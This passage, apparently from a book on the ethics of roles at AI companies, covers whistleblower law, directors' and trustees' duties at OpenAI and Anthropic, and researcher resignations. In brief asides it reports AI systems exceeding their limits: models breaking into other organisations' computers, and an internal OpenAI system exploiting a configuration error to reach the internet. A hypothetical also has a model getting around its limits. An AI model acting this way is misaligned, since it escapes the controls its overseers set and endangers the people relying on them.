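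In the European Union, the AI Act extends the rules of the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and this protection has applied since August 2026. The directive covers workers, including contractors and former employees, so a technician has the same protection as an evaluator. Workers must have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. They can go directly to a public authority, and in some circumstances to the public, for example when the authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. They have to report a breach of the law, but the AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so hiding such a risk from regulators may itself be a breach. An American employee fired by an American company in San Francisco would probably find it hard to use these rules.

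The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would fill some of the gaps in American law. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in early November 2026, after Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, whatever their jobs, if they report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger.

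Sayidali and colleagues think the bill's most important feature is that it covers a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. They point out that most states, though not New York, protect only reports of legal violations. They add that federal whistleblower law has used this standard for decades, but only for government employees. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had still not finished in early December.

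The bill mainly covers reports made inside a company or to the government, so it might not have protected conversations with METR either. A court would still have had to decide why OpenAI fired the three researchers.

Individual states may not fill the gap. A Utah bill would have given whistleblowers at AI companies a right to sue, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. One of its sponsors has proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Without that change, the bill could remove some of the SB 53 duties whose breach employees can now report, even if it left the ban on retaliation in place.

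### What the five views imply for the researchers

Voluntarists would start with the policies the three accepted when they took their jobs. OpenAI's public promises to work with outside evaluators don't release its staff from confidentiality. But when the company asked Korbak to act as METR's technical contact, it also agreed to let him do what that task ordinarily involves. If OpenAI had tolerated using Signal for such conversations, it owed him notice before treating that as misconduct. Voluntarists would want to see the assignment, the policies, and any messages that show how people at OpenAI understood them at the time.

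If duties come from a role's purpose, Korbak had a reason to help METR reach accurate conclusions about the attack. He was therefore right to object if he thought METR had too little access, even if nobody had asked him. But an inquiry like this can continue only if the company trusts the investigators with sensitive material, so protecting that material was also part of his role. The role's purpose would justify arguing with Glaese at length about access, but not secretly giving METR what she had decided to withhold.

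The professional view is least useful here because AI evaluators and the employees who help them have no established rules like the long-standing ones on what clients must show financial auditors and what those auditors may repeat. Korbak defends disappearing messages as common practice, but a habit common in technology isn't a standard that evaluators have adopted to protect the public. He may be right that companies should write the rules for contact with auditors, but evaluators would do well to write some of them too, since a company's rules will tend to protect its secrets.

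Those who base duties on special knowledge would ask what the three researchers knew and who lacked that information. The researchers deny disclosing any secrets, so they don't claim to have needed an exception to confidentiality. If one of them had disclosed the design of a less transparent model, De George would ask whether the danger was serious and whether that researcher had first tried every internal channel. Balesni says he had already reached a board member and a senior executive, which would count in his favour. But disclosing the design might have helped competitors build equally opaque systems, and METR could have assessed the danger from a description of the model's effects.

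People who think employees should keep to their jobs can support OpenAI's right to protect its designs and decide who speaks for it. Glaese was responsible for the company's secrets, and Korbak could state his objection and leave the decision to her, which he says he did. OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss him if the investigation found that he had gone further. But if it found only that he had talked a great deal to people OpenAI had told him to talk to, on an app nobody had told him to stop using, people who hold this view should side with him.

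## Directors and trustees: whose interests they must serve

The researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 addressed their open letter partly to members of its board. Directors have no manager whose instructions they can follow or blame, and they can vote to stop a release. But people disagree about whose interests they must serve. On the usual legal view, a director owes her duties to the organisation or its stated purpose, and the public merely benefits when she does her job well. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic might still seem to owe something to people in general, because both organisations' missions mention humanity.

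Suppose directors approve a model without reading the evidence that it is dangerous, and it wrecks a hospital's computers. If they owed a duty of care only to the company, they have failed the company, but the hospital's patients have no complaint against them as directors. If they also owed a duty to the public, they have wronged the patients too.

### Loyalty, care and oversight

A director's duty of loyalty requires her to put the organisation's interests ahead of her own. If she owns a chip company, she can't secretly steer a contract to it. Her duty of care requires her to inform herself before she decides. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found that the directors of Trans Union had breached this duty by agreeing to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the agreement.

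Directors must also make a good-faith effort to find out about serious problems. In 2019 the same court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder said that the board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing the subject, and that warnings about contamination had never reached the directors. An AI company's board would be in a similar position if it had no way to learn that a model had got around its limits.

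The shareholder sued over harm to the company. Customers who fell ill had to rely on other laws, although the directors' failure mattered mostly because of the harm to those customers.

Judges otherwise give directors wide discretion. If directors informed themselves, had nothing personal to gain and acted in good faith, a court will rarely ask whether they made the best choice.

### Charities, ordinary companies and public benefit corporations

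A charity has no shareholders, so its directors owe their loyalty to the charity and its purpose. If a food bank's directors spend its money on a yacht, the state's attorney general can sue them on behalf of the public, but the families who rely on it usually can't.

Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, which is close to Friedman's view of what executives owe. In a 2010 dispute over the classified advertising site Craigslist, a Delaware judge wrote that directors of a for-profit company can't defend a policy that openly aims not to maximise the company's value for its shareholders. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public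 forum, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its founding certificate. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have considered how the sale would affect public debate.

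The same section limits this duty. A director owes no duty to a person just because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. She satisfies her duties to the company and its stockholders if her decision is informed and disinterested, and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it.

Only stockholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2 per cent. A nurse whose hospital lost its computers might sue the company for negligence, but she can't sue its directors for giving her interests too little weight.

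Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* recognised this problem in 2023. It explained that customers and suppliers can negotiate terms that reflect what a deal costs them, while the general public has no contract with the company and no way to charge it for the harm it does. It said that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation made it lawful to balance public interests against profit, but left directors accountable only to stockholders. Delaware law in fact requires directors to balance these interests, but because the duty is so hard to breach and only stockholders can enforce it, in practice it does little more than permit them to do so.

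### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, it wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The next year it set up a company that could raise money from investors, but the charity's board stayed in control. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* notes that the directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders.

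A fiduciary normally acts for someone specific, as a guardian acts for a child. Humanity includes customers who want better models soon and people who want OpenAI to stop building models, and no court would let all of them sue the board. The directors' legal duties were to the charity and its purpose. The sentence in the Charter is better understood as a moral promise about how OpenAI would use its power.

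On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board said publicly, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job.

More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. According to the letter, the board had told the company's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Microsoft and other investors also pressed for his return, and Time points out that the staff held valuable equity. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

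Helen Toner, one of those three, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented things and in some cases lied. She said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

OpenAI's new board had by then hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. In March 2024 the company published a summary but not the full report. The lawyers attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust between him and the old board, and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, cited these findings in reply to Toner and said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject.

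The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive who misdescribes its safety procedures even if it doesn't think any particular product is dangerous. The main dispute is whether Altman misled the directors, and the published summary doesn't settle it. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, lawyers questioned Altman about a statement by Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, that he told people opposite things. He repeatedly said he had not seen the testimony, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

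### Having a duty and doing it well

The directors could have had a duty to act and still have acted badly, just as a surgeon can be right that a patient needs an operation and then perform it badly.

OpenAI's directors clearly had a duty to supervise Altman. A board depends on its chief executive for most of what it knows, so if the directors honestly concluded that he was misleading them, they had to act, whatever the effect on the company's value. The lawyers accepted that removing him was within the board's discretion.

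It is more doubtful that the directors used that discretion well. The lawyers found that Altman's conduct had not made it necessary to remove him, and that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without letting him respond, and without warning important people outside the board. The board also had not expected the decision to destabilise the company, which is hard to excuse because the directors knew that the company was worth over $80 billion and that hundreds of employees owned stakes in it. Toner defends the secrecy by arguing that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had learned what it was considering.

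The remark about destroying the company can be true of a charity. A charity that runs an unsafe children's home should close it, even if it runs nothing else. Here, though, closing the company would probably not have served the mission, because the staff were about to carry on the same work at Microsoft, where the charity's board would have had no say. A director who puts the mission first still has to consider how other people will respond to the board's decision.

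The board also explained itself badly. The directors may have thought they were acting for humanity, but they gave the public almost nothing to judge them by, and employees had to choose between Altman and an unexplained decision. The directors may have been worried about a lawsuit, or about exposing the people who had complained to them. But they could have said more, for example by giving the dates and subjects of the statements they thought were false.

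In May 2024 Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, wrote in *The Economist* that AI companies can't reliably govern themselves under pressure to make profits, and that governments should regulate them. Defenders of Altman could reply that the episode shows only what happens when a board loses the confidence of its staff. The staff had more than a financial motive for opposing the board, since people can sincerely believe in a leader who is also making them rich. But their opposition meant that the directors, who had full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, couldn't keep him out for a week.

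### What OpenAI's directors may consider now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. It also received a stake in the company worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

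The conditions set by the attorneys general of Delaware and California require the company's directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Their other decisions remain subject to the ordinary balancing duty, which is less strict. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require precautions or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

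These conditions leave the directors to decide what counts as a safety issue. Postponing a release because a test found a fault is plainly a safety decision. But if the directors cut the testing budget by a tenth to save money, they could call that a financial decision, even though it may affect safety more.

A director who considers only OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, can also end up recommending exactly what a stockholder seeking profit would want. She might argue that OpenAI has to release the model now, because otherwise a less careful rival will take its customers and end up building the most powerful systems. Her argument might be right. A fair check is whether she would accept it from a rival about to release a model with the same fault.

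The public can't enforce these conditions, but the attorneys general can, and they answer to voters. OpenAI's board therefore has supervisors that most public benefit corporations lack. They can supervise the board effectively only if they find out what it decided and why. The Foundation may not be much help, since its board and the company's started out with mostly the same members.

### Why Musk lost

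Musk helped to found and fund OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and now owns a competitor. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had broken a charitable trust by turning the organisation into a business. He asked the court to award up to $134 billion, remove both men and undo the restructuring.

On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury rejected his claims as filed too late, after less than two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, meaning a gain that someone has no right to keep. He said he had not understood what was happening until 2023. OpenAI answered that he had been close enough to know much earlier, and the jury agreed.

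The jurors answered only questions about these time limits for suing, according to the verdict form described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). So the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI argued that Musk had donated without conditions and had himself proposed a for-profit structure.

Musk announced an appeal, and a separate antitrust claim was still open at the time of the verdict. Even if he wins a new trial, he will be enforcing his own claims as a donor. Someone who worried about what OpenAI was building but had never given it money would have had a much weaker case.

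### What Anthropic's trustees can and cannot do

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a parent charity. The trust is meant to give the directors somebody else to answer to. It has five seats, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

The trustees hold a special share, Class T, which lets them elect and remove most of the directors. The company must give them advance notice of some major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. The trustees can also ask for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though the company may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' confidential data.

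*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, the document in which Anthropic described itself to investors, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, and would have to elect directors willing to do it.

After OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's chief lawyer told anxious investors that the same thing couldn't happen there. It probably couldn't happen over a weekend, since the trustees would have to act through the directors. But if new directors dismissed the chief executive, nothing in the trust would stop his staff from threatening to leave with him.

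*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular beneficiaries. That purpose is to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. So a trustee who ignored stockholders altogether would also fail in her duty.

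If the trustees neglect the purpose, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough, but members of the public can't. The attorney general could step in for a charity but probably can't here, because Delaware's law on trusts of this kind covers noncharitable purposes. These limits are odd for a body that exists to represent interests other than the stockholders', because if the trustees allowed a dangerous release because it was profitable, the people best placed to sue them would have profited from it.

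Stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority of them agree. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, and the required majority was to grow as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that the company hadn't said how large the majority had to be. In October 2026 the trust agreement still wasn't public, as loops complained. It is hard to see how secrecy about who can overrule the trustees protects the public, though some secrecy about an AI company's technology does.

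### What the share listing changed

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Class A shares investors bought carry one vote each. Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven founders, holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most questions, however many other shares exist. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote that share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

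Together, the trust and the founders can elect every director. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes a draft prospectus in which Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company also warned that its decisions might conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of its shares, so investors who bought anyway have little ground to complain that they weren't told.

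This protects the mission from investors who care only about profit. Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. But the arrangement also makes the mission depend more on the seven founders, who run or work in the business. Each has about 240 million shares, which would be worth roughly $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation the press expected. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but the rest would still be worth over $4 billion each. The trustees have no such stake in the company, which is a good reason for them to have the final say.

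It isn't clear that the trustees control Anthropic's board. By October the trust had filled three of the seven seats and left one empty. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the company's president; and an investors' representative. Under the rules in force just before the listing, Dario Amodei could break a tie. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that under the new rules the trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. If so, the trust can be sure of only three of the seven seats.

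Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to run that committee. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. It would be strange for a power meant to make the board more independent to let an executive help choose its members.

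In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees who hold another special class of shares agree. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trustees in October were the head of a health charity, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist who advises the government. The first group, in 2023, had included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research organisation. The current trustees may be very good at noticing when a chief executive evades a question, but they will need someone else to explain strange test results.

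The founders' control can end. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears. The trust's share has no end date.

The listing also made it much easier to sue the directors for failing to balance the interests they are responsible for. Before the listing, suing required owning 2 per cent of the company, which would cost $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Now $2 million worth of shares is enough. A foundation worried about AI could buy that many and would normally be able to challenge decisions made after its purchase. It would still have to persuade a judge that no sensible person could have approved them. A hedge fund that thought Anthropic too cautious could bring the opposite case on the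 same terms.

### Duties that the public can't enforce

Some philosophers think that a duty is owed to someone only if that person can insist on it or waive it. No member of the public can do either with a director's duties, so on this view OpenAI's Charter was mistaken about whom the board answers to.

Whether anyone can enforce a duty doesn't settle whether it exists or to whom it is owed. Parents owe it to their baby to feed it, even though the baby can't insist on being fed or waive the duty. Somebody else has to speak for the baby, as an attorney general speaks for a charity's beneficiaries. And if the local court closed for a year, parents would still owe their children the same duties.

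A critic can answer that the public isn't like the baby, because the baby's needs explain why its parents must feed it, while a director has her duties because a company appointed her to its board. The public can benefit from those duties without being owed them, just as children benefit from child benefit that the state owes to their parents.

Both sides seem to be partly right, because directors have more than one duty. Their duty to advance the mission is probably owed to the organisation. No particular person has a claim that Anthropic should cure a disease this year, so the directors don't wrong a patient who would have benefited if they choose a different project. But if directors knowingly hide a danger from a hospital that relies on their company's safety report, they wrong the people in the hospital by breaching an ordinary duty not to deceive or endanger others, which holds whatever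 Delaware's corporation law provides. Section 365 limits the duties that come with directing a public benefit corporation, and it could hardly cancel the ones directors had before they joined the board.

Their position makes that ordinary duty stronger. Directors can find out things the hospital can't and can stop a release with a vote. When a company says publicly that its board puts humanity's benefit first, it encourages people to worry less. If the board then ignores a warning and patients die, apologising only to the stockholders would not be enough.

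Enforcement still matters, because people judge their own conduct generously. Boston 25 News reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. Anthropic can also redefine the benefit. Willison (2026) found that in 2021 its certificate mentioned the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which the company later replaced with humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording may well be better, but directors who can choose both the goal and how to measure success will rarely conclude that they have failed.

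### When the evaluation lead's result reaches the board

Suppose the evaluation lead has gone over her manager's head, and a director now has her result. The company is a public benefit corporation about to sign its largest contract, and the customer may withdraw if the safety report mentions that the model got around its limits. The chief executive tells the board that the money will pay for a year of safety research.

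A voluntarist would ask what the director agreed to when she joined the board. She accepted a duty to balance the mission against the stockholders' interests, so she can't ignore either. If the company had adopted a rule like OpenAI's, she would have agreed to disregard the contract. Under either rule, she would not have agreed to help win customers by misleading them, and no stockholder could have given her permission to do so.

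Those who follow Hardimon in deriving duties from a role's function would ask what a board is for. A company with a public mission has directors partly because executives can easily confuse the company's survival with its purpose. The promised safety research is a real benefit, but the chief executive could promise the same from almost any contract. The director should ask what the money would buy and whether the company could get it honestly.

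The professional view adds little, since directors share no training or code. A lawyer or engineer on the board would still be bound by her own profession's rules.

If duties depend on knowledge, the director has one of the strongest duties of anyone in the case. She knows about the danger, she can get the result into the report by persuading a few colleagues, and she risks much less than the evaluation lead. If she votes to leave the result out, she also becomes responsible for the deception and can no longer blame it on a manager.

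People who think employees should keep to their jobs have the most demanding advice for directors. If evaluators are to leave hard decisions to the board, the directors have to weigh those decisions, and that includes hearing from the evaluation lead in person as well as from her manager. They don't have to rewrite the report themselves. If they publish a short, accurate description of the test and tell the customer about it before the contract is signed, they have done what can fairly be expected of them for both the mission and the stockholders.

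If the majority votes to hide the result, the director should have her objection recorded and tell any regulator with authority over the report. At a company with a trust like Anthropic's, she should also tell the trustees, who can't correct the report but can ask why the board approved it. If they get no good answer, they should replace the directors they elected. A trustee who waits for the next annual appointment because the company is doing well and the directors are pleasant is neglecting her main power.

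## Researchers: whether to stay, speak or leave

Most researchers at an AI company can't vote to stop a release, as directors can, or say that warning people is part of their job, as safety staff can. Someone who works on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, was hired to make the next model more capable, not to consider what it will do. People disagree about whether the public may still expect her to speak up or resign, and about whether it would do any good if she did.

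### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a well-known case of this kind for his 1973 essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism". George has just finished his doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to support them all, which puts the family under strain. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man doesn't much like them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that if George turns the post down, it will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will push the research along faster.

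Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences, so they seem bound to tell George to take the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons would take longer to develop. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. If he has to give that up whenever somebody else would otherwise do something worse, other people's plans determine how he lives.

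This gives George a good reason to refuse, but it doesn't give the public a reason to demand that he refuse. A chemist who had never thought about weapons would have no conviction to betray. If the public can ask anything of him, it is because the weapons may harm other people, so it matters whether his refusal would make any difference to those people.

### Who would take the job instead

The older chemist knows who is next in line for the job, but a researcher at an AI company usually doesn't know who would replace her. If she resigns, the company might hire someone just as good, leave her post empty for months, or recruit a researcher from a rival, which would then have a vacancy to fill.

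If her work brings the next model forward by ten days a year, and her replacement's would bring it forward by eight, her leaving would delay the model by two days a year, not ten. If her replacement also skips a check that she would have made, the harm could outweigh the benefit of the delay. But the older chemist talks only about the replacement's scruples, and replacements also differ in skill. Few people know how to train the largest models, so a company may have to replace a good researcher with a much weaker one.

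His argument also assumes that George would do some good by taking the job. George would do it by working slowly, which means accepting a salary for work he intends to do badly, and a voluntarist would call that breaking a promise. A researcher who joins an AI company and openly argues for more testing breaks no promise, but she has an effect only if someone with authority listens.

The older chemist could make the same speech to every applicant who had doubts. If they all believed him, the laboratory would fill up with people who thought it shouldn't exist. Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thinks something similar has happened there. In his announcement, as given in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but believe they have to build the technology themselves because nobody else will act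 responsibly. He called joining the race on those terms an arrogant gamble that a private company had no right to start.

Many people can argue that their company should join the AI race because its rivals are less careful. That doesn't make the argument false, and Anthropic's rivals may be less careful. But each company that joins for this reason gives the others another competitor to worry about.

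### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty, in his sense, is an attachment that keeps them from leaving straight away, so they complain first.

A manager listens more carefully to a complaint from someone who might resign. But the people who care most about a problem are often the first to resign, and then nobody is left inside to complain about it.

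Hirschman also noticed that people can leave some organisations without escaping their effects. A mother can take her child out of a bad state school, but she still has to live among the people it taught badly. Likewise, a researcher who leaves an AI company will still be affected by its models. Hirschman thought people in this position easily convince themselves that they must stay to prevent the worst, and grow more convinced as things get worse. He was thinking partly of American officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but kept their posts.

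### Four resignations

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever had led its superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI. In Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, Leike complains that his team sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered that they were willing to delay releases to meet their safety standards. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. By the end of the month, its board had set up a Safety and Security Committee. Leike had by then joined Anthropic to do similar research, so resigning did his career little harm.

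Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, left OpenAI in February 2026 because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes her New York Times essay, in which she pointed out that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. She thought advertising based on those conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody yet understands. She had joined to help the company get ahead of such problems, and concluded that it had stopped asking about them. The week before, Altman had defended the advertisements as a way to keep ChatGPT free.

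In the same week Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he led the safeguards research team. He wrote in a letter that he had achieved what he wanted to there, but that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, including bioterrorism. He had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He planned to study poetry and, according to the magazine PC Gamer, to move back to Britain and become "invisible" for a while. PC Gamer complained that the letter was vague, which seems fair, because readers couldn't tell from it whether Anthropic had done anything wrong. Hitzig had identified the decision she objected to, so readers could judge it for themselves. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported the two departures together as warnings about dangerous technology, although Hitzig's complaint was about advertising.

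Coxon's job was further from safety work than Leike's or Sharma's. He had spent about three years on pretraining, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

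He didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular misdeed. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he says he hadn't seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that a company under pressure to race will have to cut corners. He also rejects the label of whistleblower. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he thinks he only said in public what AI researchers say in private. So confidentiality gave him no reason to keep quiet, but he also offered little new evidence.

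Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he kept a stake in OpenAI. The political scientist Rob Reich asked him about it at a November event at Stanford, which Grayson covered for the student newspaper in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (2026). NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* quotes his answer: "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money." A few days later he promised to give the full value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

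His OpenAI shares don't make his warning less believable, though many people found the exchange funny. A slowdown would probably make the company less valuable, so he was arguing against his own financial interest when he called for one.

### What followed Coxon's resignation

More than 100 million people saw Coxon's announcement within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for Leike's and about a million for Sharma's. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Within a week the leaders of rival companies had agreed that AI development should slow down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council.

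Much of the industry's change of mind was under way before Coxon resigned. Altman had said in July that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials. The day before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Both companies had already paused some work after their models broke into other organisations' computers. Coxon may have made it easier for executives to say in public what they already thought, but nobody knows what they would have said without him.

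Timing alone is very weak evidence that a resignation changed what a company did. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models on 20 September, twelve days after Coxon resigned, but it did so because an internal system had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Anthropic dropped one of its own safety commitments in the month that Sharma left, and nobody thinks he caused that. If Anthropic had strengthened a commitment instead, it would have been just as wrong to credit him without further evidence.

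The size of Coxon's audience may also have had little to do with the strength of his case. Lichtenberg points out that Leike and others had made similar arguments before, often from more senior positions, and that American opinion had turned against data centres in the meantime. He adds that repetition can make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the earlier resignations to matches dropped on damp ground, which the events of the summer had since dried out. A researcher who is thinking of resigning can't count on the same conditions as Coxon, whose audience was about a hundred times the size of Sharma's.

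At Stanford, Coxon said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave. He said he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back.

### Objecting without leaving

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could control the pace of AI development. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) cites the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who says the signatories want to be able to pause if necessary.

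The letter had more than 1,100 signatures at first and eventually 1,386. Amodei and Pachocki both signed it, and in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says that OpenAI helped to shape the wording. Employees at these companies, even junior ones, therefore took little risk by signing. The letter is also weak evidence of dissent, because they were asking the government to do something their own bosses supported. An employee who wanted her company to stop training a particular model would have needed to say so elsewhere.

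Jasmine Wang, who signed the letter, guessed that signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of these companies' staff, thezvi reports. If she is right, the companies employ between 14,000 and 17,000 people, and at least nine in ten of them didn't sign. Some of those will have disagreed with the letter, while others never saw it or don't sign things. A proper survey would ask a random sample of staff, in confidence, how dangerous they think their work is. A 2022 survey asked a similar question of machine learning researchers, most of whom don't work at these companies, and the typical answer was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something as bad.

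OpenAI's staff have also objected to their own company's conduct. Brockman, the company's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns on AI policy. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May 2026 at which employees pressed an executive to explain the company's links to the fund. On 1 June OpenAI published a statement distancing itself from the fund, though one of the fund's operatives had called the company a "corporate funder" with "a say". *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff with making Brockman retreat. Seven employees also gave more than $215,000 of their own money to a rival fund that supports stricter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn,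 2026). Leading the Future had announced over $100 million.

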